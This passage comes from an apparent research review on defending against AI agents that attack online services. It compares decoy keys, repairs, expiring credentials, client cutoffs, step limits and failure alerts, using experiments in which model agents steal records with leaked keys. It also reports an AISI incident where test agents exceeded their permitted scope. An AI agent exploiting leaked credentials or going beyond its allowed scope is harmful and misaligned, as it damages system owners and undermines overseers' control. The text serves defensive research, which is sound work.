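An agent that already has a working method may have no reason to look at a decoy. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small, 9.7-billion-parameter model access to a mock records service that leaked a real key on one page and had decoys elsewhere. The model used the real key, copied the records in six requests, and never touched a decoy. The result was the same with fixed and adaptive decoys, but the two sessions used the same random seed and number of tokens, so they amount to little more than one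 observation.

The AgentSnare trial provides weak evidence of the same behaviour. Two of the 13 fixed decoys failed because the agents were already pursuing an attack they had verified.

If this pattern holds more widely, over-exploitation would make decoys beside the real route less effective, because an agent that sticks to what has worked won't explore and find them. To catch such an agent, the defender has to put the decoy on the route it is already using.

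In a second experiment, Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a false one on the same page. A model with 4 billion parameters used the false key in 19 of 20 sessions. But each session started afresh and the instructions told the model where to look, so the experiment shows that bait works in a place the agent has to visit, not that agents return to where they succeeded before.

### Repairs, expiry, limits and alerts

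The same experiment compared the bait with simply removing the leak.

| Condition | Sessions in which the model copied the records | Sessions in which the defence cut the model off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a false key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented every theft, so the false key could not prevent more, but it did help the defender detect attacks. The service had only one known weakness. A larger system might have others, and its defender would then benefit from knowing that someone is attacking.

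A repair stops both repetitive and flexible agents from using the route. Knowing that an agent perseverates would help the defender estimate how long the repair would delay it. Ye's tool test suggests the delay could be long for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and very short for GPT-5.5.

Expiring credentials work in much the same way. If every password lasts an hour, a stolen one is useless within the hour, whichever one the agent prefers. None of these trials tested scheduled expiry, but Ghifiardi tested a related measure, cutting off one client after an alert. After a login to a decoy server, the system refused the attacker's valid key within about 0.3 seconds, while an honest client completed all 100 of its requests.

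In a later test with five attacking agents, three used a false key and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after the service supplied it. They then made 58 more requests, all of which failed, and some retried the false key minutes later. The key had never worked, so these retries repeated a failure. The other two attackers kept their access, so cutting off individual clients still leaves the rest of a group active.

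These experiments also showed that honest agents may touch decoys. In one run, an honest agent already had the right key in its instructions but fetched the page with the false one, used that instead, and lost access. In another, an honest agent running on a different model saw the false key and didn't use it. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are reason enough to make any automatic response easy to reverse, and Ghifiardi's response lasted only 15 minutes.

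An operator can also limit an agent's steps, time or spending. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, the limits were 25 requests and three minutes. They stopped one session, in which the model had found the real key but kept trying it at the wrong addresses until time ran out, but not the two sessions that needed only six requests and about a minute. Limits therefore work best against agents that are slow or stuck, and tight ones would also cut off legitimate agents with long tasks. The target of an attack can't set such limits, but it can delay its answers. Roh and colleagues added two to four seconds to deceptive answers.

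Alerts on repeated failures are the measure most closely related to repetition. In the basic version of Roh and colleagues' defence, a burst of requests for missing pages marked a visitor as suspicious but wasn't enough to send it to the copy. One ARTEX run sent 31,409 requests to a page that didn't exist before it opened a decoy. A script must have sent them, because the rate was more than 200 a second, so the run is poor evidence about the model's own habits. A stricter alert would still have caught it much sooner. A second version of the defence also sent a visitor to the copy if it made 20 requests while under suspicion. In the first set of ARTEX attacks, this rule identified 9 of 39 attackers before any other signal did.

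Such alerts catch agents that loop on failure or search widely. An agent that over-exploits a working route produces few errors and might not trigger them, so the defender would have to look for unusual success. In July 2026, for example, AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems and discovered that agents in one of its own tests had gone beyond their permitted scope. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI contained the incident within about an hour. AISI did not need to predict where the agents would go next.

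### Closing a used route or watching it

Knowing that an attacker tends to repeat what worked adds little when a defender can apply a measure everywhere. It can also add little when the defender has to choose. If staff can replace only one of 20 passwords an hour and know which one the attacker has used, they will replace that one first, whether or not the attacker is likely to come back to it.

The choice is harder when the defender wants to catch the intruder or learn its goal. Closing the route protects the system but may send the agent somewhere the defender isn't looking. Leaving the route open and watching it helps only if the agent is likely to return. An isolated copy could make waiting less risky, because an agent that keeps repeating a successful attack there doesn't harm the real system. Roh and colleagues' copy handled about 95% of ARTEX's requests in a typical run on the original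 40 applications, but they didn't report how often ARTEX reused an attack that had worked.

A direct test would need a system with several equally good ways in. An agent would break in once, keep its record of how it got in, and then receive a second task on the same system. Researchers would place one hidden alarm on the route it had used, on a route chosen at random, or on the route that other agents use most. Every condition would also include ordinary alerts and expiring passwords. If the alarm caught the agent more often on its own earlier route than on the most popular one, knowing that agent's habits would help defenders beyond what they could learn from knowing the system.
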